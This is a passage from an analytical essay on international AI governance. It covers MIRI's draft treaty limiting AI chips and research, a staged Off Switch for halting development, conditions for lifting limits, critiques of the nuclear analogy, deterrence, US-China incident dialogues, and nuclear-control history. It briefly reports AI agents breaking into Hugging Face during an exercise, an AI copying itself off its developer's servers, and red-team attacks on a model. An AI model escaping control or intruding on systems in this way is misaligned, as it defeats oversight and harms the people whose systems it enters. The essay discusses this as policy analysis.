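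The table also shows a mistake in the draft. The legal deadline for all covered clusters is 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect governments to need until the second year for the smallest clusters. Many members would therefore break the agreement in its first few months without trying to cheat. Scher and colleagues discuss separate deadlines for each size of cluster in their notes, which a revised draft should probably adopt.

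Existing chips are also a problem. The drafters estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these chips, one percent of the lower figure, stayed hidden in one place, their owner could reach the ceiling in twelve days.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but the council would have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment. Chips last only a few years, whereas a country that bought the equipment and then withdrew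 could keep making chips for much longer.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. They argue that better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous models on consumer computers, which nobody could acceptably monitor. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to split training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted work to forbid and which to allow under supervision.

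Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The proposal would combine penalties with incentives, as governments did in 1994 when they set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

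This is probably the weakest part of the mechanism. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the line between a better medical model and a better general one is often unclear. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

### Inspections and force

At declared sites, members would accept continuous checks and switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. For suspected secret sites, Scher and colleagues borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in and would face at most twenty such visits a year. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence efforts and have access to everything the technical body learns.

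The procedure has a serious flaw because the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. The consensus rule also appears to cover findings of a violation, which would let the accused country block a finding against itself.

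If the council were deadlocked, members could still take what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to announce what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

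Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think this deters violators and makes it easier to limit what the attacker may do. But a country outside the agreement has promised nothing and could well retaliate. Few members would dare to strike it if it had nuclear weapons. In a dispute between the United States and China, a single veto could leave no agreed step between a complaint and coercion. Changing the voting rule would help, and negotiators can find a flaw like this much more easily in a draft than during a crisis.

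### A staged path

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. As an illustration, they describe a staged agreement that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips and develop verification methods. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and try out inspections on each other only in the third stage. The full agreement would follow, then years of work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and finally its cautious development.

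This fits uneasily with the drafters' sense of urgency. In a note to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version of the text, MIRI advises against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue for now, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand. Its team is nevertheless working on such proposals for governments that prefer them. This is sensible, since governments that won't yet accept a cap may still agree to count chips.

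### Building the Off Switch first

In May 2025, six months before the draft, the same team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda built around an "Off Switch", the team's term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. The team wants governments to build it before they agree on whether to halt anything. People who doubt that AI will escape human control could still support it, since the ability to monitor and stop AI projects would also help counter misuse by terrorists and others.

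A halt might have three phases. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. They would then pause frontier development for months or years, perhaps at first only in the United States, while they prepared the third phase, a moratorium that could last decades.

The agenda contains about 400 research questions. Some concern basic administration, such as which legal powers the US president could use to halt AI development tomorrow and who would carry out the order. Others concern how many false alarms governments should tolerate to avoid acting too late, and how widely AI could spread before a halt became impossible. Another is which parts of the Off Switch governments would need years to prepare and which they could put in place at short notice. A good answer to that question would help settle the dispute with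 Dafoe, because it would show what has to exist early under almost any plan.

The Off Switch resembles the radical optionality that Winter and Bullock recommend, but it prepares governments for one particular decision, whether to halt. It also cannot be built entirely before an agreement. The United States could prepare to shut down its own data centres on its own authority, but a worldwide switch would require information about chips in China and a way to verify it, and China would have to consent to much of this. Governments could still postpone the decision to halt, but they would have to agree on monitoring first.

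### When the limits should end

Scher and colleagues give their agreement no end date. They suggest some conditions for lifting the limits, including a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence with human goals work, but leave the details open. Lennart Finke, an ETH Zürich researcher outside the MIRI team, took up the question of when to lift the limits in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement capping training compute.

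Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found little to copy. None of them defines conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Instead, they mainly have rules for a country that wants to leave early.

Conditions for raising a cap are hard to write partly because countries can accept the same cap for different reasons. If one government fears rogue AI and another fears mass unemployment, both could sign today, but they would want different evidence before raising the limit. Companies that want to resume development would also try to meet the wording of any condition without serving its purpose, while people who oppose AI might try to keep the condition from ever being met.

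The conditions for lifting limits on AI that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about the danger. A fixed date is easy to check, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could instead require a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause one on purpose. A safe record under the limits is also weak evidence that AI would be safe after they are lifted.

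Tests of the AI systems themselves can mislead too. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They obtained harmful output in many cases, but none of them succeeded on all ten test tasks. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too early.

Finke therefore proposes to postpone the question. The cap would apply from the start, for a first stage of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the first stage by two years or let the agreement end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states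 committed themselves to research before they accepted limits, but he would postpone only the conditions for relaxing the cap.

This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it changes who benefits from a deadlock. In the MIRI draft, the limits continue until the United States and China both agree to relax them, so the more worried of the two decides when that happens. In Finke's version, the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue, so a country that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. A country could sign mainly to slow its rivals for five years.

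The two texts also differ on withdrawal. Finke would allow it in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because one frontier data centre was built in about that time and members may need to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters, and the country would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Their version offers more protection against a race, but a government that isn't already convinced of the danger would probably find Finke's easier to sign.

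### Risks of an early text

A detailed draft can focus attention on the wrong limits. Scher and colleagues reply that their numbers are only best guesses, included to make the text more concrete, and that the technical body could change them. This may be too optimistic, since precise figures tend to be hard to change once people have organised around them. American officials kept a threshold for supercomputers for years after it had stopped meaning much. The drafters could reduce the risk by publishing several versions with different limits, or by dating each number and stating what evidence would change it.

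Hostile negotiators might also rewrite the text, for example by keeping the right to bomb foreign data centres but deleting the ban on using that right to overthrow governments. Bernard Baruch substantially changed an expert plan for nuclear control before he presented it in 1946. Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection. It is not a strong reason to avoid drafting, because hostile negotiators can also write their own text. A published draft with notes on every article at least makes it easier to see what they removed.

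They do answer a related objection, that governments could use the tracking of chips and researchers to oppress people. They propose narrow powers and international oversight, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is fairly close and that its owners could control it. Other readers will see the new surveillance powers as the more immediate threat.

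Finally, a demanding draft can make its sponsors look extreme, and they may lose the credibility that Dafoe wants experts to build. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect leaders who understood the danger to act. MIRI reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked which concrete proposals would help, though it also says its staff are not policy experts.

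The preamble makes this problem worse than it needs to be. Signatories would declare that they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies the agreement. A government that put the risk at 10 percent would have good reason to sign the rest of the text but could not honestly sign that sentence of the preamble.

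The drafters accept much of Dafoe's argument. They say that the parties should write the real agreement themselves, with expert review, and they would leave many technical details to later annexes. Finke would also leave the conditions for relaxing the limits until later. Scher and colleagues recommend steps to take now, including recruiting people to work on monitoring, funding trials of verification and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. These steps all build the competence and capacity that Dafoe wants.

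Scher and colleagues identify superintelligence as the danger, AI chips as the main control point, and the United States and China as the leading states. Dafoe thought nobody could know these kinds of facts many years ahead. Scher and colleagues claim only that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, and they warn that new methods of AI development could undermine it. A government that wanted to use the text in 2028 would first need people who could tell which articles still worked.

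## The case against aiming at nuclear-style control

Dafoe and the drafters at MIRI disagree about when to write an agreement, but both consider binding limits on the most capable AI systems worth pursuing. Other analysts doubt that goal. Much of their criticism concerns the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the set of treaties, export controls and inspections that keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections, and the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both named it as a model for governing AI.

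### A technology with too many uses

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, describes non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, such as enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers already get them into China, Chinese manufacturers have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If free models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most commercial, military and criminal purposes, restricting the best chips will prevent little.

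In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) are less pessimistic about chips. They see only one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which is that both require scarce physical inputs. They think governments could restrict who builds frontier models but could do almost nothing about a model once its developer had released it for anyone to download.

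Chip smuggling into China is also poor evidence about how well a mutual limit would work, because the Chinese government has little reason to enforce an American embargo against itself. Under an agreement that limited both countries, it would have promised to find and declare smuggled chips, though it might break that promise.

AI's many uses are a harder problem. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can permit the power stations and forbid the other two activities. They see no such line in AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give the example of a small drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had found 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve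 agent VX. If a government had banned the system to prevent this use, it would also have lost the drug research.

AI Frontiers adds that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality. It allows that superintelligence might be an exception, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. Anyone who shares that doubt has good reason to find the MIRI draft absurd.

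AI Frontiers proposes upgrading the institutions that already govern particular uses of technology, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This would help with AI in medicine or aircraft but would do less about accidents inside AI companies. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. No hospital or airline had deployed the agents, so medical and aviation regulators would have had no reason to be involved.

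Klyman and Piliero would prepare rules about behaviour. Their models include the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. AI powers could give notice of serious incidents or large training runs. Governments could also accept responsibility for what their companies do, as they already do for companies' activities in space, and require companies to assess the risks of a new model in a secure facility before releasing it. Rules like these stay useful as the technology changes because they don't depend on a technical threshold. But a rule that only requires a state to announce a training run would still allow the state to carry it out.

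### The differences, property by property

Dafoe himself helped to write one of the fuller lists of differences. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempts to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, and set out seven ways in which AI is unlike it:

| Property | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | States funded and controlled it in the early decades | Companies do most of the work and will probably continue whatever governments do |
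| Secrecy | States guarded it closely, though the basic science was widely known | Knowledge is more public and international |
| Impact and spread | Few sites had it, and its economic value was unclear | Businesses use it worldwide, and newcomers can enter more easily |
| Visibility of risk | Anyone can see how a bomb is dangerous | Accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic |
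| Difficulty of safety | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | AI systems are complex and adaptive, so accidents are harder to prevent |
| Verification | States can detect tests and missile deployments from outside, and can control supplies with little disruption to industry | Developments are harder to see, and controls would disrupt more industry |
| Strategic value | It levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | It has no obvious plateau |

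Nuclear diplomacy also began in different circumstances, just after a catastrophic war and after everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. AI may not cause harm that visible before governments have to decide. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other, and had less opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Some of the contrasts have weakened since 2021. Most leading American developers now keep their models' designs secret, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Incidents like the one at Hugging Face have made accidents easier to imagine. The more hopeful remark about great powers looks doubtful now that the United States accuses China of stealing capabilities from American systems and China accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly.

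The role of private companies may matter most for planning ahead. A government that owns its whole programme can promise to limit it, but one that relies on companies first needs legal powers over them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need a domestic system obliging companies to report incidents even to warn each other of them. Legislatures and agencies may need years to create these powers and reporting systems, which a treaty text cannot replace.

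Verification also takes years to prepare, and it is more demanding for AI because the strategic value of better AI doesn't level off as the value of more warheads does. Suppose states A and B each have enough warheads to retaliate after any attack. If B secretly builds fifty more, it gains little. But if B secretly trains a better AI system that then helps build its successor, a small violation could grow into a large advantage. Inspectors would therefore have to catch smaller violations than nuclear inspectors do, with weaker tools. There is also no level of AI capability at which both sides can comfortably stop, so negotiators should expect to revise any cap.

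Because AI's risks are hard to see, an early text is more likely to address the wrong danger, since governments may worry about different things or about nothing at all. But AI is developed more openly than nuclear weapons were, which makes drafting easier. In 1944 hardly anyone outside a secret project knew enough to write a plan for nuclear control, whereas anyone can now read the MIRI draft and find its mistakes. AI also has many uses, but this is mostly a reason to write narrow limits with exemptions and no particular reason to delay drafting.

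Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the failure of nuclear control, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome. They suggest looking instead at how leaders formed their beliefs and made decisions. Their warning also applies to sceptics, who cannot infer from one failed negotiation that control is impossible.

### Weapons without a substitute

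Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing in *AI & Society*, base their doubts on a wider record. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. States that give up poison gas still have artillery, but they might have no substitute for advanced AI.

They argue that the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent is non-proliferation combined with norms about use. The IAEA mostly monitors regional powers, and the great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as the ones those countries face. Such inspections are even harder to accept for AI because AI is used in cyberattacks. A cyberweapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, whereas shells in a warehouse are just as useful after inspectors have counted them.

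This is a serious objection to the MIRI draft, under which China and the United States would both submit to continuous checks. But the historical claim is hard to test. There are few comparable technologies, and whenever great powers have limited a weapon, a critic can usually point to something they kept and call it the substitute. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. The chance of success would be about 14 percent after five comparable cases and about 5 percent after twenty. Nobody knows how many cases to count, and the rule leaves out everything specific to AI. Still, a chance of this size would justify some preparation if the danger is as great as supporters of control believe.

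Emery-Xu and colleagues don't rule out control. They think it is too soon to tell which of non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly on the most advanced AI would be most feasible. They therefore recommend policies that would be useful under all three, which is close to Dafoe's position. They also say that if governments want the public to use powerful models only through a remote connection, so that nobody can copy them, the rules must be in place before the models spread.

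### Deterrence in place of agreement

Some analysts expect threats to restrain AI developers before treaties do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapted from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Suppose A starts a project to build superintelligence. B is in danger along with everyone else if A loses control of the system, and may be at A's mercy if A keeps control. B therefore has a reason to sabotage the project, and could secretly corrupt the training run or, if that failed, attack the buildings. A expects this, so it doesn't make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

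Deterrence, like an agreement, depends on monitoring. B has to know what A is building before it can decide whether to attack, and A has to believe that B would find out. Yet deterrence appeals to people who think neither side could check whether the other was keeping a promise. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that AI was unlike Cold War arms control because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted by the Associated Press).

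The risk of war also depends on what each side thinks the other believes. Suppose B thinks A's project might end in disaster for B, and a war would be equally bad for B. B then gains from sabotaging the project if this lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises the chance of war. Say sabotage would prevent the disaster half the time and carry a 10 percent risk of war. If B puts the chance of disaster at 40 percent, sabotage lowers it by 20 percentage points, so B gains. If B puts it at 10 percent, sabotage lowers it by only 5 points, so B loses. A's leaders could therefore provoke a war by accident if they underestimate B's fear.

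Sabotage may also only delay the project, and B would then have to attack again. If each attack carried an independent 10 percent risk of war, five attacks would together carry a risk of about 41 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers in advance by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, making data centres more transparent to rivals, and building them far from cities. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, adding features that reveal a chip's location, and protecting model weights from theft. Much of this would also help states verify an agreement. The MIRI draft itself relies on threats of sabotage as a last resort. In practice, the two proposals differ in whether states have agreed beforehand on what they may build and who may use force.

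States that deter each other can also reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when each could already destroy the other. MAIM might therefore give states time to negotiate an agreement, but it could equally convince leaders that they don't need one.

### Who would control the controllers

An international authority strong enough to stop others from building dangerous AI would itself be powerful, though how powerful would depend on its design. An inspectorate could learn secrets and stop projects, while an international monopoly would own the most advanced systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on many separate developers would, but might reduce national sovereignty. A monopoly would also put more power in one place. If a government or faction captured it, no independent project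 would be left to compete.

A more immediate complaint for most governments would be that a few leading countries were writing rules to preserve their lead. Chinese state newspapers reacted this way in September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the China Daily compared the companies' proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times said the real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI.

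These newspapers speak for a government that wants its own companies to catch up, and they were attacking company proposals rather than a treaty. Their complaint would still be a reasonable objection to many treaties. A cap that froze each country's current stock of chips, for example, would preserve the American advantage however fairly inspectors enforced it. The MIRI draft gives China an equal veto, which answers China's complaint but not India's or Brazil's.

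China is preparing domestic controls on AI, which CNA describes as a system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. People who fear an international authority can support measures like these because each government keeps its own powers. They would also have reason to settle voting rules, appeals and access to the benefits of AI before one country is so far ahead that it no longer needs to bargain.

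### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics of the nuclear analogy expect the wrong thing from it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be much alike.

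One use is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted the idea of deterrence, and other researchers have combined the logic of arms races with that of patent competition. In a model of the second kind, Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can, surprisingly, increase danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Nuclear history also provides warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies defeated the security of the American bomb project. He concluded that an AI project could not put off safety work until the end in the hope that secrecy would preserve its lead. Another study in the review, by Jeffrey Ding, found that rivals need more trust to share safety technology when it is more complex, because each side risks exposing secrets. This limits how far one can generalize from Klyman and Piliero's example of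 the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union.

Finally, the comparison widens the range of options people will discuss. In the 1940s, governments seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear technology, so a similar proposal for AI is not automatically absurd.

The reply is a good argument against ignoring nuclear history altogether, but it gives little support to a nuclear-style treaty. Hatz selected works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, and people who found the comparison useless were less likely to write such works. Her review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether it helps governments make better decisions. AI Frontiers could also answer that studying the IAEA takes time away from work on more practical institutions.

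Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would be.

### Shared terms before rules

Liu Chong wants to start with that shared understanding. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Choi's report for the Korean news site Newspim, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, described Liu's proposal on 30 September 2026, shortly after the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

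Liu thinks AI changes too fast for governments to draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous systems. He proposes that the United States and China agree first on terms for the risks, and then on responses that become stronger as the risk grows. They would need common answers to questions such as how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not need to adopt the same industrial policy or hand over technology or model weights.

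A simple hypothetical version might have three levels. If an AI agent disobeyed its instructions inside a test, the developer would tell its own government. If the agent broke into outside computers, that government would warn the other government within a day. If nobody could stop the agent, both governments would suspend similar training runs. Without a common definition of a break-in, one government might report every failed attempt while the other reported only break-ins that caused damage, and the first would wrongly conclude that the second was hiding something.

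*超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"; Qi, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to begin this way. Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, classifies AI risks by their severity and by how easily people can identify them. He argues that when countries perceive the severity differently, they become unequally willing to cooperate and take unequal precautions, which causes friction. Common terms would at least reveal such a disagreement, though they could not settle it.

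Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But officials have no obligation to act on definitions that scholars agree on.

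Liu's colleague Li Yan would also begin with modest steps but is more open to rules. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, an article on why AI needs safety red lines, she suggests that the United States and China notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. She also wants limits on military uses and a multilateral framework that could set red lines for competition. Godek and Elmgren also argue for starting small in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend setting up a permanent forum before a crisis, with regular meetings and a narrow agenda, modelled on the one in which American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea.

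Liu's plan is easier to accept than a treaty partly because it requires little of China. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because their most advanced models are closed to outsiders. He also wants the two countries to keep managing risks together even if their technological competition intensifies, which would let Chinese developers keep catching up. An American negotiator could fairly ask for equal disclosure from Chinese laboratories.

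The plan could also go further than its modest start suggests. If the two governments agreed on when developers must stop training, they would in effect have agreed to a limit, and each would want a way to check that the other's companies had stopped.

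## What was foreseen about nuclear control before the bomb

A novelist described atomic bombs, and an attempt to control them, 32 years before anyone built one. Physicists and officials wrote proposals for control in the year before the first test. Dafoe takes this history as evidence that people can foresee the outline of such a problem but not the details that determine its outcome. How strongly the history supports that conclusion depends on what these people foresaw and how hard anyone tried to plan.

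### H. G. Wells and Leo Szilard

In *The World Set Free*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1914) imagined a war that begins in 1956 and leaves nearly two hundred places burning from atomic bombs. He wrote the book in 1913, drawing on a chemist's account of radium. In the story, 93 leaders meet on a mountainside above Lake Maggiore, give up their separate governments and proclaim a world republic. They then set out to control "every atom of Carolinum", the invented element that powers the bombs, "and all the plant for making it".

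Wells also imagined how a ruler might cheat. A Balkan king pretends to submit but hides bombs under a barn, and sends an aeroplane to destroy the new government. The government's pilots shoot it down and find three bombs with nothing to show where they came from. The government grounds all Balkan aircraft, offers rewards to informers and sends searchers, who catch the king moving the rest of his bombs at night.

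Someone drafting an agreement today would recognize the novel's scarce material, the factories that process it, the undeclared stocks, the inspections and the informers. But inspectors would have far more trouble with Wells's bombs than with real ones, because small bands of fanatics in the novel can make his with simple apparatus, whereas the real ones needed enormous factories. His political predictions were less accurate than his technical ones. In a 1921 preface, he admitted that the story's misses far outnumbered its hits, and that leaders who voluntarily reshaped the world had so far remained a dream.

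The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard became fascinated with atomic energy because of the novel, according to the Nuclear Museum. In London in 1933, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of atomic power. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, each new neutron can set off another reaction, and the number of reactions doubles at every step. After eighty doublings, there would have been more than 2 × 10^24 reactions in total, about one for every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

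Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. The patent he applied for in 1934 gives examples with beryllium and carbon, and relies on a double neutron that nobody had observed. The beryllium reaction he hoped would multiply neutrons uses up energy instead of releasing it. An earlier version named uranium and thorium as candidates, but he removed that passage. An official who read the patent in 1935 would have had good reason to ignore it.

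Szilard nevertheless wanted it kept secret, and the British authorities did not publish it until September 1949, a month after the first Soviet atomic test. In early 1939, just after chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, he also asked fellow physicists to stop publishing results on chain reactions. This embargo failed at first because a French group refused to join and reported that spring that fission releases extra neutrons. American physicists did stop publishing such results in 1940, but the embargo then failed because the absence of their papers was itself a clue. A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed it, concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

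The patent itself would have been useless to anyone trying to control the bomb. But because Szilard had done the work behind it, he saw what fission implied as soon as he heard of it. Dafoe expects this kind of benefit from early planning.

### A control treaty written in 1935

If Szilard and a few international lawyers had drafted a treaty on atomic weapons in 1935, they would have known about neutrons, artificial radioactivity and Wells's novel, but nobody had yet discovered fission or made plutonium.

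| Subject | What they could have written | What they could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No state may build an explosive powered by a nuclear chain reaction | Very little, since this wording would still work today |
| Materials | An international body controls every material that can sustain such a reaction | That the materials were uranium and plutonium |
| Factories | The body owns or inspects the plants that make these materials | What the plants would look like |
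| Quantities | Nothing useful | How many kilograms a bomb needs |
| Institution | The League of Nations supervises the body | That the United Nations would replace the League |
| Main parties | The European powers and Japan | That the United States would build the first bomb, with the Soviet Union as its rival |

The most serious gap was in foreseeing which material to control. Drafters of a control agreement who relied on the examples in Szilard's patent would have sent inspectors to monitor the beryllium trade.

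A cautious drafter in 1935 could have done better by listing every known radioactive element and letting a panel of scientists revise the list. The list would have included uranium and thorium. Uranium had few uses then, and companies mined its ore mainly for radium, so tracking it would have been a small burden. The list would also have covered plutonium indirectly, because reactors make plutonium from uranium. Hospitals would have needed an exemption for radium.

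The drafters could not have filled the other technical gaps so easily. One route to a bomb is to separate uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the rest of the metal. Nobody can write a procedure for inspecting a separation plant before engineers have some idea how to build the plant.

The treaty would have failed anyway, because no government would have accepted inspections to prevent a weapon that the leading nuclear physicist of the day had dismissed. Germany had also announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933, and the United States had never joined. If someone had retrieved the draft in 1945, it would probably have saved a few weeks. Only the general parts still worked, and those were easy to write once people knew about the bomb.

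Within six years, people could have drafted a much better treaty. By the end of 1941, physicists had identified both uranium-235 and plutonium as bomb materials, and the Manhattan Project, the American project to build the bomb, was starting. A small team with access to the physicists' results could have written a treaty that named the right materials more than three years before the first test.

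### The plans for controlling aviation

In the 1930s, the dangerous technology that people wrote detailed plans to control was the aeroplane. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), by the historian Waqar Zaidi, follows these proposals from Britain in the 1920s to their peak at the Geneva disarmament conference of the early 1930s. Their supporters feared bombers but didn't want to ban aircraft, which they thought would bring countries together through trade and travel. They wanted an international body to regulate or own civil aviation, and an international air force to punish aggressors. The most radical schemes the book describes would have transferred existing airlines and air forces to the League of Nations.

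The people who drew up these plans knew far more about their subject than a nuclear planner could have known in 1935. They could count aircraft, visit factories and estimate how quickly a mechanic could turn an airliner into a bomber. Their plans still failed, because the major powers would not give up their air forces and Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933. This partly supports Dafoe's view that geopolitics is among the things planners cannot predict. But it was hardly surprising that governments wanted to keep their bombers, and better forecasts would not have helped the planners much in persuading them to give them up.

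Zaidi also argues that the plans reflected Britain's enthusiasm for aviation and its strength in the air, as well as fear of bombing. Foreign governments could reasonably have suspected that an international air force would preserve Britain's advantage.

The idea returned during the Second World War, when Britain and the United States were planning the United Nations. Its supporters got a version into Article 45 of the UN Charter, but the article only asks members to keep national air units available for joint action. A decade earlier, the plan had been for common ownership of aircraft. The UN never formed an air force (Cambridge University Press, 2021), and governments did not make the national units available.

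The plans may have had more effect on the atomic debate. Zaidi argues that internationalists' response to the bomb built on their response to the aeroplane. In both cases they proposed to put a technology with peaceful uses under an international body of experts, backed by force. The chapter on Britain in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* finds that older campaigning groups, such as the New Commonwealth Society, did more than the scientists' associations to spread proposals for atomic control there. Early planning had therefore left organisations that could quickly take up a new cause.

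It is harder to show that the American physicists borrowed from the aviation plans. Anyone reasoning from the fact that the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb might propose an international authority without knowing of those plans. If the physicists did borrow, it may also have done harm. David Lilienthal, who helped write the American plan of 1946, said in 1963 that he and his colleagues had been obsessed with finding a single solution for the atom. Zaidi thinks the proposals were more varied than Lilienthal remembered.

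### Five documents from the last year of the war

Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, raised the question of how the bomb would affect international relations after the war in a report to senior officials in December 1942 (Bush, 1942, in *Present Status and Future Program*). The first sustained argument for international control came nineteen months later.

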